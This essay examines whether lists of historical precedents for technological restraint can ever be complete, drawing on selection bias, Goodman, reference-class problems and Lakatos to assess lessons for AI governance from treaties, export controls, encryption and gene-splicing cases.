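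It is less obvious where to look for negative cases, since people have left an almost endless number of things unrestrained. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, propose including only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. Suppose the researcher added 1,000 harmless inventions, such as the paper clip and the umbrella, that nobody opposed or restrained. The rate of restraint among unopposed technologies would fall from 8 in 40 to 8 in 1,040, which is less than 1 per cent, while the rate among opposed technologies would stay at 20 per cent. Opposition would now appear to make restraint 26 times as likely, although nothing about the original 200 technologies had changed.

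Researchers still have to decide in which cases the outcome was possible. When a factor is a matter of degree, Mahoney and Goertz tell them to choose a cut-off and justify it. *Appendix F*, which explains the choice of cases in a study of government intervention, objects that such choices are subjective and always open to challenge. It tried two cut-offs, the median and the average of each factor, and could rule out hardly any cases with either. It then drew four negative cases at random from those in which intervention had looked most likely.

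If a researcher assumes that restraint was possible only where the public objected, this excludes every case without opposition, and the researcher can't test whether opposition made a difference. A better rule would use a condition separate from opposition, such as whether officials knew of a hazard and had the legal power to act. But officials sometimes look into a hazard only because the public complains, so this rule would also exclude some cases where nobody objected but opposition might have led to restraint.

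Geddes gives another example, which shows that it matters how researchers use negative cases. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by foreign military threats. She examined some countries that had no revolution, but not to test that part of her theory. Geddes took nine Latin American countries that met Skocpol's other conditions, including powerful landowners and self-governing villages, and looked for military defeats that had led to invasion or loss of territory. Bolivia had a revolution within twenty years of such a defeat, but seven other defeats were not followed by revolution in that time. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes concluded that this cast doubt on the theory.

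Another political scientist, Jasjeet Sekhon, replied that she had overlooked the possibility that foreign threats merely make revolution more likely. A rough count suggests he has a point. The nine countries had a combined total of about 1,400 years of independence. The twenty-year periods after the eight defeats make up about 160 of those years and contain one revolution, while the other 1,240 contain two. Revolutions were therefore about four times as frequent after a defeat. Three revolutions are too few to establish that defeat makes revolution more likely, but the seven defeats that weren't followed by one don't rule it out. Likewise, a long list of protests that failed to stop a technology doesn't rule out that protest makes stopping one more likely.

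### What studying only successes can achieve

Besides proving that restraint is possible, a list of successes can help explain it. Geddes considers studies of successes "ideal" for working out how something happens and for suggesting causes, which researchers can then test on other cases.

Ragin (2023), in *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, defends such studies more strongly. Students and colleagues often asked him how to analyse cases that had all ended the same way, and he developed a method for it, although the textbook answer was "Don't do it." He argues that explaining why an outcome is more common in some groups than in others differs from explaining how it comes about. A survey might find that marijuana use is high among musicians, but to learn how people become users, the sociologist Howard Becker had to study users. Ragin looks for conditions that most of the cases share and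 treats the combination as a possible recipe for the outcome.

AI Impacts' three cases could be a reasonable start on a recipe for restraint. But Ragin himself calls the method primarily descriptive, and it would not have revealed the problem in the invented table. Public opposition would be included in the recipe because it preceded 80 per cent of the successes.

Researchers can also support a causal claim without a sample of technologies by following a single case closely, which they call *process tracing*. They work out what evidence each step of a proposed explanation should have left and then look for it. For example, AI Impacts reports that geoengineering research was taboo among climate scientists until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. If lack of money or technical difficulty had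 been the main obstacle, one editor's intervention should not have had such a quick effect. Growing interest in climate change might also explain the increase, which a historian could check by counting papers on other climate topics in the same years.

Limiting a study to one case doesn't remove every danger. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that selection bias should concern qualitative researchers even if they don't care whether their findings apply elsewhere. Mikkelsen (2017), in *Negative Case Selection*, is less concerned and considers process tracing of successes alone possible and valuable, but still recommends negative cases as a check on the explanation. One of Mikkelsen's examples is Nina Tannenwald's study of the "nuclear taboo", the moral objection that she believes helped keep American leaders from using nuclear weapons again. Tannenwald also examined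 the decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some people had protested, but moral arguments were less prominent than in later decisions. If they had been equally prominent in 1945, they could hardly explain why later leaders held back.

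## Why the class of relevant cases has no fixed boundary

Better archives would recover some lost cases, and better sampling would bring in the technologies that went ahead. To call a list of precedents *necessarily* incomplete is to claim more than that such work remains undone. It means that a compiler with every record, unlimited time and no bias still couldn't finish the list. The main argument for this claim is that nothing settles in advance which cases belong. It has four premises:

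1. A list is complete only relative to a class, because "complete" means that no member of the class is missing.
2. On a list of cases relevant to advanced AI, membership depends on which similarities to AI matter.
3. Which similarities matter depends on what causes attempts at governance to succeed or fail.
4. People compile the list to find out what those causes are.

Someone compiling a list would therefore need to know what makes restraint possible before she could tell whether the list was complete. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner, which is on Thierry's list. The airliner is a poor guide to AI systems that companies pay for themselves if projects end mainly because governments stop paying for them, but it may be a good one if they end because many people object to a nuisance that benefits a few. She can't decide whether to include the airliner until she knows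 why Congress dropped it and kept paying for other projects. Negative cases raise the same difficulty, because judging where restraint was possible requires a view of what makes it possible.

This argument doesn't affect lists meant only to show that restraint is possible. It matters more for claims about how often restraint occurs or what causes it, because a missing case could change the conclusion.

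### Goodman on similarity

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argues that everything is like everything else in some way. If so, a compiler can't avoid the question of causes by listing whatever cases are most like AI. Goodman counts any collection of things as a property that its members share. Given an AI model, a nuclear reactor, a weedkiller and an umbrella, four collections contain both the model and the reactor: the two alone, the two with the weedkiller, the two with the umbrella, and all four things. Four also contain both the model and the umbrella. In a world of *n* things, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² such properties, so by this count AI is no more like a reactor than like an umbrella.

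Goodman argues that the importance of a property changes with the context and with the person comparing, so counting only important properties does not fix the boundary. At an airport check-in, a bystander may group suitcases by colour and shape, the pilot by weight and the passengers by owner and destination. His remarks on experiments apply most closely to compiling a list of precedents. Two runs always differ somehow, and whether the second repeats the first depends on the hypothesis the scientists are testing. They need at least part of a theory before they can recognise a repetition.

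In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a formula that accounts for many of the judgements people make about likeness, so Goodman goes too far when he dismisses similarity as "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". The formula adds up the features that two things share and subtracts those that only one of them has, giving each feature a weight that can vary with the context. Suppose someone compiling a list of precedents considers only two features of AI, that rival armies race to obtain it and that most industries can use it. A nuclear warhead has only the first feature and the steam engine only the second. If she gives the arms race a weight of 3 and industrial use a weight of 1, AI scores 3 − 1 = 2 for likeness to the warhead and 1 − 3 = −2 for likeness to the steam engine. Swapping the weights swaps the scores. The formula doesn't determine the weights, so to choose them for a forecast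 she has to know which feature has more influence on how governments treat a technology.

Past cases don't settle which class to use, even when they all agree. Goodman's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) calls the "grue-paradox", concerns emeralds. A stone is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Quine (1969) attributes our expectation of green to a sense that green emeralds belong to a kind, then remarks on the "dubious scientific standing" of kinds and similarity in general. Mineralogists don't have to rely on intuition, because they know that traces of chromium or vanadium colour the stone, but nobody has a comparably secure theory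 of what makes technological restraint succeed.

### One question in three classes

People who estimate chances by counting face the same difficulty, which philosophers call the *reference class problem*. An insurer may group a 19-year-old with other drivers under 25, but the same person may also be a nurse, live in a village and own a van, and each of these groups may have a different accident rate. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that versions of the problem arise for all the main accounts of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency. He proposed treating conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another, as the basic notion. On that view, a forecaster should always state what the chance is conditional on.

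An insurer that used the narrowest class available, such as 19-year-old village nurses with vans, would have too few drivers to count. Similarly, the narrowest class for advanced AI contains only advanced AI. But insurers make thousands of predictions, so they can see which groupings work. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case, which is what a forecaster of AI governance faces.

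Consider the question of how governments will control the most capable AI systems over the next twenty years. At least three classes are defensible.

| Class | Why AI might belong | What happened in earlier cases | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Rival states want it, and misuse could be catastrophic | States signed treaties on some weapons, but the strongest kept their nuclear arsenals | A few states keep the most capable systems and restrict who else can obtain them |
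| General-purpose technologies | Most industries can use it | Steam and electricity spread widely, and laws adapted over decades | No government limits the technology as a whole, and rules deal with its effects |
| Hazardous industries | Companies sell something that can harm customers and bystanders | The United States set up regulators for several industries and later loosened some of the rules | A regulator supervises AI companies, perhaps less strictly as time passes |

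Scholars have used all three. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI both to nuclear technology, for its irreversible risks, and to the Industrial Revolution, for its effects on work and productivity. For hazardous industries, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) recounts how early American regulation concentrated on railways, banks and food safety. Congress created independent commissions that combined technical expertise with some distance from politics, beginning with the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. Criticism of regulation grew in the 1970s, and the government deregulated airlines, trucking and telecommunications.

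Choosing a class doesn't determine the forecast either. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) notes that the United States has regulated privacy largely through separate rules for separate industries, and infers that it might regulate AI the same way. Someone who classes AI as a hazardous industry could therefore predict either one new AI commission or a few AI specialists in each existing agency. A source case can also belong to several classes. Hatz finds researchers using nuclear history to discuss international security, treaties and domestic safety rules, so "nuclear" might mean a bomb in one argument and a power station in another.

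Makrehchi recommends using all the comparisons at once, with ordinary standards and audits for most uses of AI and stricter measures, such as independent audits and international coordination, for extreme uses. This works well when the uses are separate, but it helps less with a single model that accountants use for tax returns and an army could use for cyberattacks, because precedents from the weapons class and the general-purpose class lead to conflicting forecasts for the same product.

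Maas holds instead that no analogy is wrong in itself, only more or less suitable for some value or regulatory aim. His survey for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like…*, covers 55 analogies for AI, including "weapon", "critical strategic asset" and "generally enabling technology". An aim narrows the search, so someone who wants to prevent the theft of AI models can study how companies and armies guard secrets and ignore the steam engine. But she still has to know why some of those efforts succeeded to decide which cases are relevant.

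### Reference class tennis

The choice of class can change a numerical estimate by a factor of more than 1,200. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction within fifty years in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which he calls rough and non-academic. Treating AI as one more alleged extinction threat, alongside asteroids and engineered diseases, gives an average of about 0.005 per cent. Treating it as the arrival of a more capable species, and counting how many other species such arrivals wiped out, gives 6.7 per cent.

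The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such disputes "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He describes three people arguing about whether AI could transform the world suddenly. One grouped the idea with prophecies of a new age, which by his count had never come true, and expected nothing to happen. Hanson grouped it with rare jumps in the pace of growth, such as the beginnings of farming and industry, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky himself compared it to the origin of life. He points out that whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled one of these and not the others.

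Yudkowsky accepts predicting from earlier cases when the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble each other. For example, a student who handed in her last three essays a day or two before the deadline will probably do so again, however early she plans to finish this time. He thinks AI is too different from farming for this method to work. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never treated his projection as settling the question, and that Yudkowsky's own concepts, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", also needed a track record.

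Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection "informative but not all that damning". Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing several shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. His own overall estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is too wide to settle much, but the comparison shows that the more alarming figures depend heavily on what humans did to other animals.

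### Choosing the class by decree

A list of cases can be complete if whoever compiles it defines the class by a fixed criterion instead of by relevance. For example, she could use an official register to list every US federal regulator in existence on 1 January 2026, and anyone could check the result. Researchers have taken a broadly similar approach in searching US federal agencies for AI precedents.

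She still had to make the difficult judgement when she chose the register. It leaves out the gene-splicing halt of 1974, which scientists themselves called, and all treaties and foreign regulators. It also leaves out hazards for which Congress never created an agency, so it selects cases partly by their outcome. She might learn from it that American regulators are usually created after disasters, but not whether disasters usually lead to new regulators. To defend the register as a guide to AI, she would have to argue that the causes that shaped these agencies will also shape AI governance.

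Stipulating a frame, meaning a defined set from which cases are drawn, is still useful. The compiler can't quietly drop an awkward case, critics can find omissions, and any frequency she reports has a known denominator. Sceptics can openly dispute the choice of frame and repeat the count with a different one. If frames that omit different cases give similar answers, the exact boundary matters less.

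### Revising the class and the theory in turns

The circle isn't hopeless, because compilers begin with some knowledge of causes. Medicine provides an example of how people can work their way out. Doctors long confused typhus with typhoid. In the nineteenth century, some noticed that only certain patients had ulcers in the intestine and began to classify those patients separately. Researchers later found that different bacteria cause the two diseases. A rough class led to a better description, which led to a better class and eventually to the causes.

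Goodman described a similar procedure for justifying rules of logic, which philosophers later called *reflective equilibrium*. People amend a rule if it permits an inference they can't accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend. Someone compiling precedents could start with technologies that experts called dangerous and notice that restraint was more common where only a few companies made the product. She could then add industries that nobody thought dangerous, some with few producers and some with many, to see whether the pattern holds.

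Doctors could test each revision on thousands of new patients, and microscopes gave them evidence that didn't depend on how they had grouped the patients. A compiler may have only thirty cases. If a product with only three makers goes ahead, contrary to her theory, she can decide that it was really a weapon and that weapons don't belong in the class. Doing this often enough would protect any theory. She can guard against it by writing down the revised class before she looks up how the new cases ended. Process tracing also helps, because its results don't depend on where she draws the boundary.

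Compilers can make progress in identifying relevant cases, but they can never be certain where the boundary lies. A new finding about causes may bring in cases that looked irrelevant and remove others. A compiler might still list every relevant case by luck, since the circularity argument shows only that she couldn't know her list was complete.

### New cases and new features

A list that is complete today may be incomplete next month. For example, AI developers paused some of their own work in 2026, and no list from 2025 could include those pauses. Old entries also change when a government repeals a ban or a company revives a product. A cut-off date formally solves the problem but excludes recent cases, which may resemble advanced AI most closely. New events can also make older cases relevant. Once AI companies have paused voluntarily, earlier examples of manufacturers halting their own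 products become more interesting.

Even a complete list of past cases might lack the features that matter most in the target case. Makrehchi mentions AI systems that improve themselves in a feedback loop, and autonomous ones that plan and coordinate with each other. Arms control has no precedent for inspecting a missile that could work out the purpose of the inspection. Familiar features may also combine in unfamiliar ways. If six yes-or-no features affect how governance turns out, there are 64 possible combinations, so a list of 40 cases leaves at least 24 without an example. A technology that is profitable, easy to copy and useful to armies might have no precedent even if each of those features is common.

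### The view that AI has no precedent

Some people conclude that history is no guide to advanced AI. Makrehchi explains their reasoning, though he doesn't fully accept it. If AI systems speed up their own development and spread faster than regulators can respond, standards, laws and treaties may all fail together. Yudkowsky would rather reason directly about how self-improving AI would work, even if the resulting predictions are weak and vague, than draw confident predictions from past events that differ from it in so many ways.

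To call something unprecedented is to compare it with everything that came before. As Goodman observes, no two things share all their properties, so every technology is unprecedented in some respect. The claim is interesting only if the new feature affects how governance turns out and no earlier case had it. Showing this requires searching the past with a theory of what matters, just as compiling precedents does. Freitas-Groff writes that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented" and then fits it, loosely, into six reference classes. This is consistent because something can be new as a whole and still have familiar parts. Governments would still rely on inspectors, courts and export controls, which have long records.

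This reply doesn't prove that AI has a useful precedent. The search might confirm that it has none, and then people should put less trust in any forecast drawn from history, including the forecast that institutions will adapt. Makrehchi himself makes that forecast after listing seven great upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concluding that all were "rapid but still governable". He gives no rule for choosing the seven, and whether an upheaval was governable depends on whose institutions one considers. After 1492, European states absorbed the exchange of crops, animals and diseases with the Americas, but the Aztec and Inca empires did not survive the conquests that came with it.

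His proposed tests for a break with the past are more useful because they can be checked against evidence. The tests are whether simple trends still predict what AI systems can do, whether the systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, whether audits and incident reports reduce harm, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years. Writing in 2025, he saw signs of both continuity and a break.

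### Incomplete in principle or only in practice

A list is incomplete in principle, and not just in practice, if even perfect records and unlimited, unbiased effort would not complete it.

| Reason for incompleteness | Kind | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| People lost records, kept them secret or never made any | Practice | Perfect records |
| Compilers choose cases by how they ended | Practice | A search that ignores outcomes |
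| Nobody can be sure which cases are relevant before knowing the causes | Principle, though it rules out certainty more than completeness | A stipulated frame |
| New cases keep arriving | Principle | A cut-off date |
| Advanced AI may have features that no past case had | Neither, since the gap is in history itself | Experience with AI |

An open-ended list of everything relevant to advanced AI is therefore "necessarily incomplete" in the sense that nobody could ever declare it finished, but a dated list with a stipulated frame is not. Whether a list is incomplete in principle or only in practice doesn't show much about how many cases are missing. Lost records are only a practical obstacle, but they could hide most of the cases there have ever been, while a list that is open-ended in principle might lack only the past week's events.

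## Counter-examples and the failures of governance they reveal

An open-ended list of relevant cases is never complete, but anyone can test a lesson drawn from it by looking for a *counter-example*, a case that conflicts with the lesson. How much a counter-example matters depends on what kind of claim the lesson is.

A single genuine exception refutes a claim that something always or never happens. South Africa built nuclear weapons and later gave them up, as Vermeer notes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. This refutes the claim that no country gives up nuclear weapons once it has built them, but not the weaker claim that countries rarely do. By Vermeer's count ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, and one in ten is still rare. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory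 in 1991, and including them would raise the figure to four in thirteen.

A case tests a claim about causes only if the supposed cause was present. For example, the Soviet Union cheated on the treaty that banned biological weapons, but this can't count against the claim that inspections stop states from cheating on arms treaties, because that treaty had no inspectors. Iraq is a better test because in the 1980s it worked in secret on enriching uranium while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited its declared nuclear sites.

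Only a case of restraint without a given factor can refute the claim that restraint *requires* that factor. For example, biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 without a treaty, which refutes the claim that only treaties bring restraint. No single case can refute the weaker claim that a factor makes an outcome more likely, as Sekhon said about foreign threats and revolutions.

### How to respond to a case that doesn't fit

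The philosopher Imre Lakatos worked out the possible responses for mathematics, where it is easy to see what each one costs. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a teacher and students discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. They have noticed that if *V* is the number of corners, *E* the number of edges and *F* the number of faces, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. The teacher offers a proof by the French mathematician Cauchy:

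1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and has a surface of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Losing a face lowers the total by one, so the flat network should total 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Take the triangles away one by one. Each time, the network loses either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and a corner, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which makes 1.

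A student then describes a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 4.

One classmate wants to abandon the formula, because "a single counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten." Another, Delta, denies that the hollow cube is a polyhedron and redefines the word to exclude it. Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*. Delta answers the class's further counterexamples with more definitions, until somebody suggests defining a polyhedron as a solid that obeys the formula, which would make the formula impossible to refute but uninformative.

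In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, the next instalment, a student called Beta instead narrows the claim, excluding solids with cavities, then those with tunnels, and finally all but convex solids, which have no holes or dents. The teacher objects that some convex solids may still be exceptions, and that Beta may have excluded many other solids that obey the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes one of these, a cube with a square hole drilled through it. It has a tunnel, but its 16 corners minus 24 edges plus 10 faces give 2.

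The teacher prefers to find the step in the proof that fails. If someone cuts a face out of a solid shaped like a picture frame, the rest won't stretch flat. The proof assumed that it would, so the teacher adds this assumption to the claim as a condition. A small cube sitting on top of a larger one meets that condition, but the combined solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Here the step with the diagonals fails. The top of the larger cube is now a ring around the smaller one, and a single cut across a ring leaves it in one piece, so the cut adds an edge without adding a face. The teacher adds a second condition, that a cut across any face divides it in two.

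The philosopher Gregory Currie expresses this method in symbols by replacing the claim that every *P* is *Q* with the claim that every *P′* is *Q*, where *P′* stands for the conditions the proof needs. The method also improves how people classify things. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes a remark that polyhedra at first had little more than their name in common, and that a classification based on theory replaced the naive one only after centuries of proofs and refutations. Doctors similarly improved their classification of diseases when they separated typhus from typhoid.

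Supporters of a policy usually have an account of how it works, and a counter-example can show which step fails. For example, the Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons program after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, which contradicts the claim that treaties remove the weapons they ban. A defender of the claim could reply that a government which signs in bad faith hasn't really joined, that treaties work except on biological weapons, or that treaties work only if members can detect cheating. A defender could even call the treaty a success because the Soviet Union had to hide its program. All these replies fit the facts, but only the one about detection helps judge a proposed treaty on another technology.

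According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos later demanded something similar of scientific theories. Each new version should predict something the old one didn't, and some of those predictions should come true. He admired Newton's theory because it could be used to predict when Halley's comet would return, and complained that Marxists only explained their failed predictions afterwards. An amended claim about governance should likewise hold in cases that weren't used to amend it.

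### Why early electric cars lost

People sometimes disagree about whether a case is a counter-example because they disagree about what happened. The failure of early American electric cars seems to contradict the claim that people adopt any technology that works and is worth the money. *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021) describes petrol, electric and steam cars as equal contenders in 1900. Ten years later, petrol cars dominated. Maas attributes this to buyers seeing petrol cars as more masculine. If he is right, a good product lost for a reason that had little to do with its quality, and the counter-example is genuine.

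Taste and engineering are hard to separate, which complicates the common objection that people rejected electric cars because batteries were poor. The energy a battery can store has risen roughly fivefold since 1990 alone, and a car's image looks minor beside such a handicap. If people rejected electric cars because they weren't good enough, the claim stands. But electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and drivers didn't have to crank the engine by hand.

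Taalbi and Nielsen instead blame the lack of electricity, using data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942. They explain in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles* that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance. They were small and light, and in the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. But limited access to electricity confined their makers to urban areas. Even in the early 1930s most homes had a poor supply or none, partly because private power companies couldn't make money from supplying them. By then manufacturers had long been committed to petrol.

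Their model suggests that if electricity grids had spread 15 or 20 years sooner, electric cars would have come out ahead, especially in cities. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021), a commentary on the study, reports a possible market share of 68 to 79 per cent. These figures come from a simulation, and Taalbi and Nielsen think the most plausible result would have been a split, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. Their evidence on range and price is more direct, and it weakens the argument from batteries. Improvements in batteries since 1990 don't show that the electric cars of 1910 were worse than the petrol cars of the time.

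If grids were the obstacle, the claim should be that people take up a technology that works and is worth the money *once the things it depends on are in place*.

### "A disaster brings sensible policy"

People who expect an accident to make governments act sensibly can point to real cases. Two years after journalists exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1972, Congress passed a law that led to review boards for research on people. Even this success had a drawback, according to AI Impacts, because the boards helped delay human challenge trials of covid vaccines until after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods.

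The Iraq War is a more serious problem for the claim. On 11 September 2001 the terrorist group al-Qaeda, then based in Afghanistan, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which had taken no part in the attacks. President George W. Bush and his officials argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and might pass them to terrorists. Iraq had made such weapons, used chemical ones against Iran and its own citizens, and obstructed inspectors for years. It readmitted the inspectors in late 2002, when an invasion looked likely, but the United States attacked anyway. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles.

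Before the attacks, such a war had seemed unlikely. Bush had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy and against rebuilding other nations, and his senior officials disagreed. Vice-President Dick Cheney and Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted to use American power against hostile governments, while Secretary of State Colin Powell was wary of acting without allies. The Project for the New American Century, a conservative group, had called for the removal of Iraq's government since the late 1990s.

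The attacks gave Cheney's side the upper hand. He was especially afraid of a larger attack, because war games had suggested that terrorists could kill millions by releasing smallpox in an American city. The public hadn't been demanding an invasion of Iraq before the administration began to argue for one.

The failure mode is a *misdirected response*. A disaster makes people willing to act, and an organised group uses that willingness against a target it had already chosen. The attacks also led to sensible measures, such as stronger cockpit doors on airliners, but one disaster can lead to dozens of policies, and anyone who looks only at the wise ones can make the original claim seem true. Many officials did believe that Iraq had the weapons, but they were also quick to accept evidence that fitted their fears, which weakens the argument that they acted reasonably on what they believed at the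 time.

A disaster makes drastic policies easier to adopt, and governments tend to adopt whatever an influential group has ready, whether or not it deals with the cause. The people with a plan ready may not be those who understand what went wrong. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 is an example. AI Impacts considers it a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public saw it as a reason to abolish nuclear power, which campaigners had wanted for years. The quality of the plans people have written before a serious AI accident therefore matters a great deal.

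### "A treaty removes a banned weapon"

The Chemical Weapons Convention is good evidence for this claim. It opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Members had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under international inspection, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks.

The older Biological Weapons Convention has a worse record. States began signing it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975 as the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. It has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and, at about the same time, set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme behind a civilian front. Biopreparat grew to employ tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites to turn anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory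 in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, did not publicly admit until 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

The failure was *covert violation*, and the obvious explanation is that the 1972 biological weapons treaty had no inspections. People who trusted the treaty had assumed that its members could tell whether the others were complying. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and a better record, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inspection. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, so a biological weapons plant is easier to disguise than a store of nerve-gas shells. This ease of disguise may help explain both why negotiators left inspections out and why the Soviet Union thought it could cheat. If so, adding inspectors to the 1972 treaty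 might have achieved little.

Iraq's nuclear programme is a counter-example to the simplest amendment, that a treaty works if it provides for inspections. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspectors at the sites it declared, but it carried out secret work elsewhere. Outsiders learned the full extent of that work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency responded with an optional additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, including some that a state has not declared as nuclear sites.

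All these cases fit the claim that a treaty removes a banned weapon if inspectors can find it where its owner would hide it, or if the owner would gain little by keeping it. The second condition covers the United States, which renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because its leaders thought them of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. But anyone can say afterwards that a state that complied must have had little to gain, so historians should judge the gain from what military planners wrote at the time.

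### "Export controls contain a capability"

An export control requires sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. The usual example of success is nuclear exports, where the main suppliers have coordinated limits on the trade in nuclear materials since the 1970s. Vermeer writes that dozens of countries could build or acquire nuclear weapons but only ten have done so, although treaties and alliances also helped.

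American controls on encryption turned out worse. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s hardly anybody outside government had a use for it. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate in secret without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them. According to Vermeer, the agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research, then warned an engineers' association that a conference on cryptography would break arms-export rules. After Congress held hearings, the NSA changed its approach and in 1979 began to discuss the problem with universities. They agreed on a limited security review, which worked for a time.

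The US government classed encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Companies could generally export it only in a weak form, or with a copy of the key set aside for the authorities. In the 1990s the usual limit for mass-market software was a key of 40 binary digits, or bits. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, such keys. A computer that tried a million keys a second could test them all in less than 13 days, and a hundred such computers could do it in about three hours. Within the United States, companies could sell software with 128-bit keys, of which there are 2⁸⁸ times as many.

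Meanwhile banks, shops and hospitals were moving onto the internet and needed strong encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that spread online. Other campaigners printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let police with a court order decrypt calls, but dropped the plan after an outcry.

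Three years later a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. That same year a federal court ruled that the Constitution protects source code as speech. By 2000 the government had removed most of the controls.

The encryption case is only a partial counter-example. Vermeer judges that the controls "very likely" did limit the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But motivated users still got it, and they may have been the ones who most worried intelligence agencies. The controls also made American software companies lose sales to foreign rivals and slowed Americans' adoption of strong encryption. Many programs kept the weak "export-grade" option for years after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers and websites into using it, and Vermeer links the practice of weakening encryption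 for export to flaws that researchers found in emergency-service radios in 2023.

Vermeer defines a governance failure as an outcome that people broadly consider bad and results from a breach of existing controls. The Soviet weapons programme fits this definition. So does the creation of the first gene-edited babies, announced in 2018 by a Chinese scientist who had violated his government's regulations and went to prison for it. But much of the harm from the encryption controls came from companies that obeyed them and sold products with weak encryption. Anyone who looks only for broken rules would miss this harm and the invasion of Iraq.

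The governance failure in the encryption case was the spread of an intangible good under commercial pressure. Encryption methods were already intangible in the 1980s, before export controls on them came under serious strain, so the ease of moving software across borders doesn't by itself show that such controls can't work on information. Many more businesses later came to want strong encryption. Vermeer also blames the breakdown of the earlier consensus, after companies felt excluded from decisions. These changes happened together, so the case doesn't show which mattered most.

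Export controls probably contain a capability only while it depends on physical goods from a few suppliers who aren't giving up a large market. Otherwise, the controls mainly delay ordinary users. If this is right, American controls on advanced AI chips should hold better than controls on a finished AI model, which is a set of files. But chip makers want to sell abroad, and that commercial pressure could still weaken the chip controls.

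### "Strict safety rules protect people at an acceptable cost"

In 1974 biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments. The next year about 140 people, including scientists, lawyers, journalists and government officials, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the research should resume under specific restrictions. American guidelines soon reflected their recommendations. Vermeer reports that many people regard this as a model of how to govern a technology whose risks are uncertain. There is stronger evidence that the rules were not too burdensome than that they protected anybody, since nobody knows whether there would have been an accident without them.

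Opponents of strict rules often cite nuclear power. The United States, which continued to license reactors under strict rules, is a better test of their argument than Italy, which banned nuclear power altogether. AI Impacts claims that American safety oversight has made nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. As a result, companies built fewer of them and the country burned more coal, which kills people through air pollution. AI Impacts estimates that replacing American coal power with nuclear power could also save tens of billions of dollars a year.

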